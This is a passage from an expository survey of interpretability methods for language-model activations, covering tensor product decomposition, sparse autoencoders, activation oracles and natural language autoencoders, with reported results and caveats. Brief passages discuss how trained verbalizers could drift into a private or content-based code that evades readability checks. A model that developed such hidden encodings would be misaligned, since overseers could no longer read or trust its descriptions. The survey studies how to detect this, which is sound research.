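Counting from both ends always does well, partly because it is the most flexible scheme. It has 21 roles for sequences of up to six digits, compared with six for counting from the left, and it can reproduce the simpler scheme by ignoring the distance from the right. Its score of 0.99 on copying therefore doesn't mean the network counts equally from both ends. McCoy and colleagues describe the roles as mildly bidirectional, because counting from the left alone already gives 0.87.

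They then applied the method to four networks that encode English sentences. The errors below are relative to the method's error on random vectors.

| Sentence encoder | Bag of words | Place in the syntax tree |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Skip-thought | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SPINN | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.27 | 0.17 |

For InferSent and Skip-thought, a bag of words did almost as well as any scheme that encoded word order. The gap was larger for the other two models, which build their vectors along a syntax tree. To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers gave the copies to classifiers trained on the original vectors. On average over three tasks (sentiment, paraphrase and similarity), the bag of words preserved the classifiers' predictions about as well as the other schemes. But in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier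 made its original prediction 76% of the time with SPINN's tree-based copies and only 58% of the time with its bag-of-words copies.

Specially constructed sentences also showed that the encoders are somewhat sensitive to word order. If positions are counted from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", since both differences leave "now" in third place. If they are counted from the right, adding "now" changes the positions of the other words, so they no longer cancel and the equation fails. In such tests, a bag of words fitted all four encoders worst, and counting from both ends fitted them best, with one near tie. The average error on ordinary sentences had largely hidden this sensitivity, much as it hides the "not" in the toy example.

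### Learning the roles

A high error may only mean that the researchers didn't think of the right roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) therefore had a network called ROLE learn the roles itself. They gave it 50 unlabelled roles and trained it to copy the vectors of a recurrent network that translates commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump".

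The recurrent network translated 98.5% of new commands correctly. When ROLE's reconstructions replaced the real vectors, the network's decoder was still right 94.8% of the time. The best hand-designed scheme, which used neighbouring words as roles, reached 44%, and none of the others exceeded 11%. Without ROLE, one might have concluded that the vectors had no symbolic structure.

ROLE scored 94.8% when it could give a word a weighted mixture of roles, which is not really a symbol. Forcing it to pick one role per word lowered the score to 81.7%. Retraining the rest of the approximation on these single roles raised it to 92.4%, so the mixtures contributed little.

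ROLE did not find much more structure in the four sentence encoders. The bag-of-words error was 68% higher than ROLE's for the Stanford sentiment model and 27% higher for SPINN, but only 7% higher for InferSent and 5% lower for Skip-thought. ROLE could have matched the bag of words on Skip-thought by giving every word the same role, so its training must have missed a better solution. A high error can therefore result from the fitting procedure even when the roles are learned.

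### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the same idea into a general measure of compositionality, the degree to which the vector of a whole depends on its parts in a regular way. It requires a tree for each input x that shows how its parts combine, a distance δ between vectors, and a rule for composing two vectors into one. A program then learns a vector for each basic part, choosing the whole set η so as to minimise

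Σ δ(f(x), f̂_η(x)),

where f(x) is the network's vector and f̂_η(x) is the vector composed from the parts. The distance that remains for an input is its tree reconstruction error.

In one experiment, Andreas used word vectors in which each two-word phrase also had its own vector. The composition rule was addition. The error was low for "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project", and high for "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg". It correlated at −0.34 with people's ratings of how far a phrase's meaning follows from its words, which is modest but in the expected direction. A high error is informative here because it means that no vectors for "nest" and "egg" that suit their other uses add up to the vector for "nest egg".

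A low error is informative only if the composition rule is restricted. Andreas proves that if any rule is allowed and every input has its own tree, some rule gives zero error, because it can look up the right vector for each combination. A language model is itself such a rule. Running it again on the original text rebuilds every activation exactly, so by this standard the text describes the activations perfectly, although it doesn't show how they are organised.

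The error can also be low because the vectors contain very little information. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described two objects in a code of letters and a listener had to identify them. Pairs whose codes had a lower error lost less accuracy on new objects, but they also tended to communicate worse overall. Many of these codes were trivial, such as those that used the same message every time. Measuring the fraction of variance explained would reveal that case, since identical messages leave no variance to explain.

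Another safeguard is to compare the error with a baseline. Some vectors are easier to decompose than others whatever the labels, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), which deals with images, divides the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies tree reconstruction error to language models. It looks for the function that best predicts a phrase's vector from the model's own vectors for the phrase's two parts.

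### The Hyperdimensional Probe

All these methods take their descriptions from the input. The Hyperdimensional Probe, which Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, reads the description from a language model's activations instead. It gives each of 2,996 concepts a random code of 4,096 entries, all +1 or −1. Multiplying two codes entry by entry binds the concepts together. For the unfinished text "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", the target code is

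sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso).

A neural network with tens of millions of parameters learns to predict this code from the activations at the last token, before "peso" has appeared. Multiplying the predicted code by the code for "Mexico" gives a vector close to the code for "peso", and comparing that vector with the codebook identifies the word.

Across six language models, the predicted codes had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the targets, but shuffled activations gave 0.50. This baseline is probably so high because the two bound pairs disagree in about half of the positions, where their sum is 0. If zeros count as −1, three quarters of the target's entries are −1. A network that always outputs −1 then gets 75% of the entries right and a cosine of 0.50, exactly matching the baseline. The real probe got about 93% right, so it made roughly 70% fewer errors than the baseline.

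Bronzini and colleagues then changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The probe found the missing word 83% of the time, while the models ranked it first only 35% of the time. However, the word pairs were the same as in training, so the probe could have learned that "Mexico" in a text about currencies goes with "peso", even if the model's activations contained only "Mexico" and not "peso". Shuffling the activations lowered the score to 8%, but it would do so whether or not they encoded "peso", because it also hides "Mexico".

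Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A method that translates activations directly into the model's vocabulary, without training on the pairs, found the missing word 54% of the time. The probe also extracted no concept from about 90% of arithmetic analogies in the two models examined, although its training texts included analogies of that kind. Testing the probe on word pairs it had never seen would be more decisive.

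The main version of the probe shows that a code can be predicted from an activation. It doesn't reconstruct the activation from the code, so it doesn't show how much of the activation the code accounts for. In a preliminary version that did both, a network compressed activations into a code for the language of the text, then reconstructed them with a cosine similarity of 0.96. A language label can't distinguish one German sentence from another, so either the code contained extra information or activations can be reconstructed this closely without information about what the sentence is about.

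The researchers also used the rebuilt vectors to switch a model's output from one language to another, which worked between 20% and 96% of the time, depending on the languages. In their example, a French text about a place in Utah continues in Spanish, as intended, but the topic also changes to a village on the Costa del Sol.

### Symbolic descriptions of large language models

Two papers from August 2026 apply tensor product decomposition to current language models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied seven models and examined GPT-OSS-20b in most detail, on tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They replaced the models' vectors with copies computed by a single equation,

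W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors of a symbol and its role, W is a matrix and b a constant vector. The models' behaviour remained largely the same.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) reports both variance explained and the feed-back test for small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers. The reconstructions explained 94% of the variance, and the decoders gave the right output from 99.97% of them. The missing 6% hardly mattered to the task, unlike "not" in the toy example.

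For three large language models, the copies explained over 60% of the variance, compared with over 90% for three text embedding models. All the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with only the subject, verb and object changing. These three words determine the whole sentence and therefore the activation, so the unexplained variance can't come from a symbol missing from the description. The equation adds up a separate contribution for each word, so unless the fit was poor, the unexplained variance must come mostly from effects of particular combinations of words. Zhang and McCoy analysed the language models' activation at the full stop, and suggest that the figure is lower for these models because that activation wasn't trained to represent the sentence.

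### Sufficient, but not necessarily unique, readable or used

If the error is low compared with a sensible baseline, and the rule for rebuilding is simple, the description is enough to rebuild the vector approximately. Other descriptions may work equally well. In the sorting experiment, all six sets of roles scored between 0.88 and 0.92, which is too close to single one out by score alone.

Even with fixed roles, the equation has many solutions, because W can undo any invertible linear change to the symbol or role vectors. W can also sum the entries of a tensor product along diagonals, which is how Plate's circular convolution works. A perfect fit therefore can't show whether a network uses tensor products or holographic representations.

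A low error on familiar sentences is also compatible with treating "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated symbols, each with its own vector. That description would fit those sentences at least as well, because the equation also adds one vector per word-role pair. But it would have no vector for a new combination. McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" became the subject. This is good evidence for reusable words and roles, though it doesn't rule out other schemes that reuse them.

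A sufficient description may also be hard to read, and a low error doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out what it means. ROLE describes a command as a list of words with numbered roles, and the numbers have no stated meaning. Soulos and colleagues had to work out by hand that role 30 always belongs to "and", that role 17 appears only in commands with "after", and that roles 8 and 46 mark the last word before and after it. They eventually wrote rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of new commands.

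A low reconstruction error doesn't show whether the network uses the description. The feed-back test shows that a copy contains what the decoder needs, but the copy may contain more. For example, counting from the left scored 0.90 on sorting, although sorting doesn't require positions. As with probes, changing one part alone is the stronger test. Soulos and colleagues subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role and added the one for "around", and the output changed as predicted, even after several replacements in a row. In the 2026 study of large models, moving "clever" from the subject to the object made the model behave as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

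Zhang and McCoy compared such edits with patching, which copies a whole activation from one run of a model into another. They used the equation to calculate the difference between "linguist" and "actor" as the subject, then changed the activation by that amount. Across layers and positions, the effects on the model's answer correlated above 0.999 with those of patching. The edit left the rest of the activation in place, including everything the equation didn't explain. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the part that represents the subject, but not that the three words and their roles would be enough on their own.

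## Can an opaque vector be rewritten so that each dimension has a meaning?

Rotating a vector can give each meaning its own dimension only if the vector has at least as many dimensions as meanings. Language models probably represent far more properties of text than their activations have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites each activation as a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, in which each dimension is meant to have a single meaning.

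### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the word "feature" for a property that a network represents, and assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

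Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, "animal", "plural" and "food". It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction.

| Word | Features present | Vector | Animal | Plural | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | animal | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
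| bread | food | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| dogs | animal, plural | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| chickens (on a menu) | all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "dog" and "bread", the correct feature scores 1 and the others are negative, so a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, removes the interference. For "dogs", the ReLU leaves the two correct features at half strength. But "chickens" has all three features, and their directions add to zero, so it gets the same vector as a word with none of them. The scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

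Neither dimension has a single meaning. The first is positive for animals and negative for plurals and food. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then restore them. If the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. If each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues built these networks to study superposition, and say it is very unclear how much of this behavior carries over to real networks.

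### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, an activation resembles a sum of random code vectors for which nobody has the codebook. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the codebook from the activations alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic version, which works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activation x at one layer for each token.
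2. Encode x as a longer vector, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E). It may have 65,000 dimensions where x has about 2,000.
3. Decode h into a copy of the activation, x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Each column of W_D is a direction in the original space, and h determines how much of each direction goes into the copy.
4. Adjust the matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

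The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ, chosen by the researcher, times the sum of the entries of h, which are all nonnegative. This second term pushes many of these entries to zero. The columns of W_D have a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making h tiny and the columns huge.

In the three-feature example, the code (1, 0, 0) gives a perfect copy of "dog". But if λ is 0.2, the loss for this code is 0.2, while the loss for (0.9, 0, 0) is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training produces a copy that is slightly too short. If λ is 2 or more, the best code is all zeros, and the copy retains nothing of the original vector. A small λ gives better copies but allows more dimensions to be active, which makes the code harder to read.

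Newer designs limit the number of active dimensions more directly, which avoids the shrinking. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of h. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per activation across a batch, so some activations can use more entries than others. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### Meaning comes afterwards

The training loss does not measure whether the dimensions have a meaning. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy the loss just as well. A person or a language model labels the dimensions only after training, as with neurons.

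An autoencoder can have a low training loss without having interpretable dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited dimensions could copy every activation perfectly, using just one active dimension for each. It would be a look-up table with one entry per activation, and nobody would learn anything from it. The loss also doesn't reward separating features that people would distinguish but that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says this limit applies to any method trained only on reconstruction.

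The penalty can also distort otherwise readable features. Every pig is a mammal, so suppose the activation for "pig" is the sum of a "pig" direction and a "mammal" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. With a dimension for each, the entries of h add up to 2. A single dimension pointing halfway between them can produce the same copy with an entry of only 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce a "pig" dimension that includes being a mammal, and a "mammal" dimension that is inactive for pigs. This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a dimension that seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on an arbitrary 5% of such words, so a zero doesn't always mean that the property is absent.

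### Are the new dimensions easier to read?

Labels fit the new dimensions much better than they fit ordinary neurons. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described each of 100 random neurons and then used its description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 57% to 67% of the time for ordinary models of different widths, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gave 90% for dimensions of a sparse autoencoder. The two tests used different models, so they give only a rough idea of how much better the labels fit. *Sparse Transformer* also reports 87% for a model that was sparse from the start and needed no rewriting.

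Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and scored them on eight measures. For one measure, they trained a probe on the single dimension that best separates texts with a certain property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Every autoencoder did significantly better on this measure than the model's own dimensions, which scored 0.65 at the layer they studied. The improvement is modest, though. Korznikov and colleagues got 0.72 with an autoencoder on the same test and layer.

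The designs that copied activations best did not generally do best on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn both broad and specific features by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, copied activations somewhat less well than TopK and BatchTopK, but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries gave better copies and better labels for every design, but they also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active dimensions as a compromise, since fewer tend to be easier to read and more give better copies.

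An autoencoder can score well without finding the features that produced the activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial 100-number vectors, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

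This was a very hard test. By the rule for random code vectors, d > 8k ln n, reading 20 features out of 3,200 with a simple threshold takes about 1,290 dimensions, even with the codebook. Still, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the vectors contained enough information to find them. TopK had the advantage of being set to the right number of active features, which nobody knows for real text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), reports that in another artificial test, with 128 features, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

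Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some part could not be fully trained. One version kept every direction in W_D at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its scores were close to the ordinary autoencoder's on labels (0.87 against 0.90), single-dimension probes (0.69 against 0.72) and edits to the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that current tests can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, but say they are criticizing the tests, not judging the method.

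The restriction still leaves each direction plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of these activations, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random. This is a better baseline for readability because a label describes when a dimension is active, which the encoder determines. Only about 30% of its dimensions had a label score above 0.7, and its single-dimension probes scored 0.65, no better than the model's own dimensions. Training the encoder evidently makes the dimensions more readable.

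### Readable features of an untrained model

Readable dimensions may also reveal little about what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The label scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Label scores fell to about chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

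The control suggests that this happens because a random network still receives a consistent vector for each token and passes much of it on. An autoencoder can therefore find a dimension for "trainers" or one for "papers". Such dimensions are readable, but they describe the input rather than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each dimension. In trained models, dimensions in later layers were less tied to single tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. For example, one dimension in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to terms about economic development. In random models, dimensions stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. An average label score hides this difference because a label for a single word is easy to write and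 test.

### Do two runs find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each dimension in one with a dimension in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a dimension as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

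The two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 dimensions on Pythia-160M, but only 30% of their 131,072 dimensions on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the dimensions in a typical run still had no counterpart in any other run. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the older λ penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones. Earlier studies of such λ-penalty autoencoders on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap using smaller dictionaries.

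Dimensions without a counterpart in the other run had lower label scores on average, but many were readable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. A dimension can therefore have a clear meaning without being part of the one correct list of features, if such a list exists. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the result of a run as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Data alone can't determine the meaningful axes, and in practice two runs don't produce the same axes even with the added assumption of sparsity.

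### Do readable dimensions help?

If sparse autoencoders isolate the concepts that a model uses, a probe trained on their dimensions might need fewer examples or be less affected by misleading ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. It compared probes trained on up to 128 autoencoder dimensions with ordinary probes trained on the whole activation, in four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data.

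The autoencoder probes did not help on average in any of these conditions. With plentiful data, they beat the ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the tasks. Combining the dimensions from every token in a text raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. On these tasks, the rewriting rarely made information easier for a linear probe to use, although in principle it could have.

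A dimension's label can be misleading. One dimension, labelled as mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The dimension wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so it was responding to the English words more than to the concept.

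The readable dimensions were more useful for noticing things nobody had asked about. When the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing, a dimension for full stops did surprisingly well, which led the researchers to discover that the AI texts in the data more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could have found this by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens and seeing where it responded most, but the autoencoder's dimension already had a label. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction per task, while an autoencoder splits the evidence into several parts that a person can inspect separately.

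Results on steering (changing a model's output by editing its activations) are less settled. In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods at both steering and detecting concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders perform about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, if one selects and labels the features properly. They call this a partial rebuttal. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partly suppressing a concept was more precise with autoencoder features than in the base model. Lamsiyah and colleagues, however, cite a test of switching a model's output language in which a plain direction in the activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder 42.3. They caution that the two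 methods edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the cause of the gap.

Edits can also test whether the model uses a feature. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment that asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The features came from a transcoder, a related network that imitates part of a model's computation instead of copying an activation. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an edit can also change the answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their October 2026 survey separates four claims: that an autoencoder recovers the true features, that its features have clear meanings, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. The evidence is strongest for clear meanings, at least for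 many features.

### What the rewritten vector leaves out

The autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues turn a vector of 2,304 numbers into a code with 73,728 dimensions, of which typically 160 are active. A person can then read a list of 160 items, many with a useful label, instead of 2,304 numbers that mean nothing individually. The code loses some information, since the vectors reconstructed from it explained at most about 85% of the variance in this setting.

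Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the missing part, x − x̂, in three language models. A linear map from the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the missing part's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and often about half. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the autoencoders were missing some directions systematically. Larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part, which suggests that it contains features the autoencoders had not yet learned.

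By contrast, the rest of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active dimensions did not change. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one for this unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately and had less readable features. Leaving out either part made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Some of what the model uses may therefore not consist of sparse features in fixed directions, in which case a bigger dictionary of the same kind won't capture it.

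The code may preserve a text's words even though it loses part of the activation. With 160 active dimensions, it gives 160 equations for the activation's 2,304 unknown numbers, so infinitely many vectors share each code. But real texts produce only some of those vectors, and two texts get the same code only if the difference between their activations doesn't affect the active dimensions. Even without the strengths, the list of active dimensions can hold about 1,640 bits, enough in principle to distinguish an enormous number of texts. A program with the exact code might therefore identify a text that a person with the labels could not.

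A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that identifying a text and describing it can require different features. Anthropic values sparse autoencoders for studying safety-related behaviour, but calls many of their features "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic fellows therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the one trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

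A language model then judged both kinds of features. It picked the right turn out of ten random ones 95% of the time using the ordinary features and 74% of the time using the averaged ones, often because the ordinary features were specific to words or phrases in the text. But it preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. Choosing among ten random turns is much easier than recovering the words of one, so the 95% accuracy doesn't show that the ordinary features preserve the text.

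## Can a vector be translated into plain language, and is the translation right?

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of labelled dimensions, but a reader still has to work out what they mean together. Some researchers instead have a language model describe the activation in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but the model can write a plausible one without using the activation.

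### Asking a language model about an activation

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. It copies an activation from the model under study into a second model while the second model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model's continuation is the description. Other methods fine-tune the second model to answer questions about activations, using texts for which researchers already know the answer. For example, the text may include an earlier instruction for the model under study to bring up quantum mechanics. Models trained to answer arbitrary questions this way are called activation oracles.

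A correct answer from the second model may reflect something the target model worked out. But the second model could also have recovered the text from the activation and worked out the answer itself, or already known it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They first used simple factual questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. A fine-tuned model that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly on average. Llama, given only the text and the question, also answered 64% correctly, so we can't tell from these questions whether the activations contributed anything beyond the text.

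Li and colleagues then taught the target model invented facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. Neither Patchscopes nor the fine-tuned model could report any of these facts from the target's activations. Next, they taught such facts to the fine-tuned model but not to the target. A method that relied only on the target's activations should have scored zero, but the fine-tuned model averaged 27%, slightly more than the 24% it averaged when both models had learned the facts. Its answers evidently came from its own knowledge, or from guessing among the few answers it had learned.

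Activation oracles have similar problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that they can often answer by paraphrasing the words near an activation, because most of their training consists of predicting those words. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, the oracles did no better than chance, or barely better. For instance, when asked to predict the target model's answer to an arithmetic problem, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A related post, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, reports a score of 0.55 for predicting which of two answers the model was about to choose, where guessing scores 0.5.

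### Natural language autoencoders

Training an activation oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows most of what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by judging a description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model, a verbalizer that describes activations and a reconstructor that turns the descriptions back into vectors. It works as follows:

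1. Run a text through the target model, record the activation h at one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer sees neither the original text nor the target model's reply. It writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
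3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where h was recorded. Take its activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned vector. The result is the copy, ĥ.
4. Measure the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor and the verbalizer are trained to keep this error small on average. The reconstructor learns by regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer's output consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with lower errors get higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

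If the copy is also scaled to length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity between h and ĥ. The score therefore depends only on the direction of the activation, and the description doesn't have to convey its length.

### What keeps the text readable

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the description. The verbalizer and reconstructor could learn a private code in which nonsense strings stand for directions, and the error could still be zero. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

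Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start to help prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts cut off at a random point and listed the features a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Before any reinforcement learning, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

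The other safeguard is a penalty on changes in the verbalizer's writing. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word with those it had after the warm start. With a constant β that sets the strength of the penalty, the verbalizer is in effect trained to maximise

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. A new way of writing has to reduce the error by enough to outweigh the penalty.

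After training, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance. But the warm start may also have influenced the content of the descriptions. The verbalizer learned to describe a model's processing from the guesses of another model, Claude, which had seen only the texts and was asked what a language model "must be thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

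To test for a private code, researchers altered the descriptions and gave them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, as expected, since that removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, these tests can't rule out a code based on content. For example, if the verbalizer mentioned a king whenever a text had a certain formal tone, that mention would survive paraphrasing and translation.

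### How much do the last few words explain?

A score of 0.6 to 0.8 is hard to judge without a comparison. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides one for Qwen3-8B, an open model. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance on new documents.

They compared this with a variant of the autoencoder whose verbalizer reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions. That variant scored about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Much of its score could therefore come from quotation. The control shows that a string of recent words can score 0.64 without explaining anything about how the model processes them. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary version's score, or the Claude autoencoders'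 scores, comes from quotation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbalizer can't simply reproduce its input, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the texts can be longer. However, copying a short passage may be enough for a good score. They found some verbatim quotation in their descriptions, though it did not dominate.

### False claims about the text

Some claims in a description are about the text, so they are easy to check. One description correctly identified the subject of a passage as Korean historical records but also named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check many such claims and found that a substantial share were false. Claims about the theme were right more often than names and quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims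 stayed roughly the same throughout training.

A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also raised the reconstructor's error more than deleting false ones. Both patterns hold only on average, so neither can show whether a particular claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and testing any important conclusion by another method.

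Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the errors by rewarding accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several continuations sampled from the target model, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. When they added this score to the reward for a final 50 rounds of training, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was in the verbalizer's ability to detect concepts that researchers had added to the activations.

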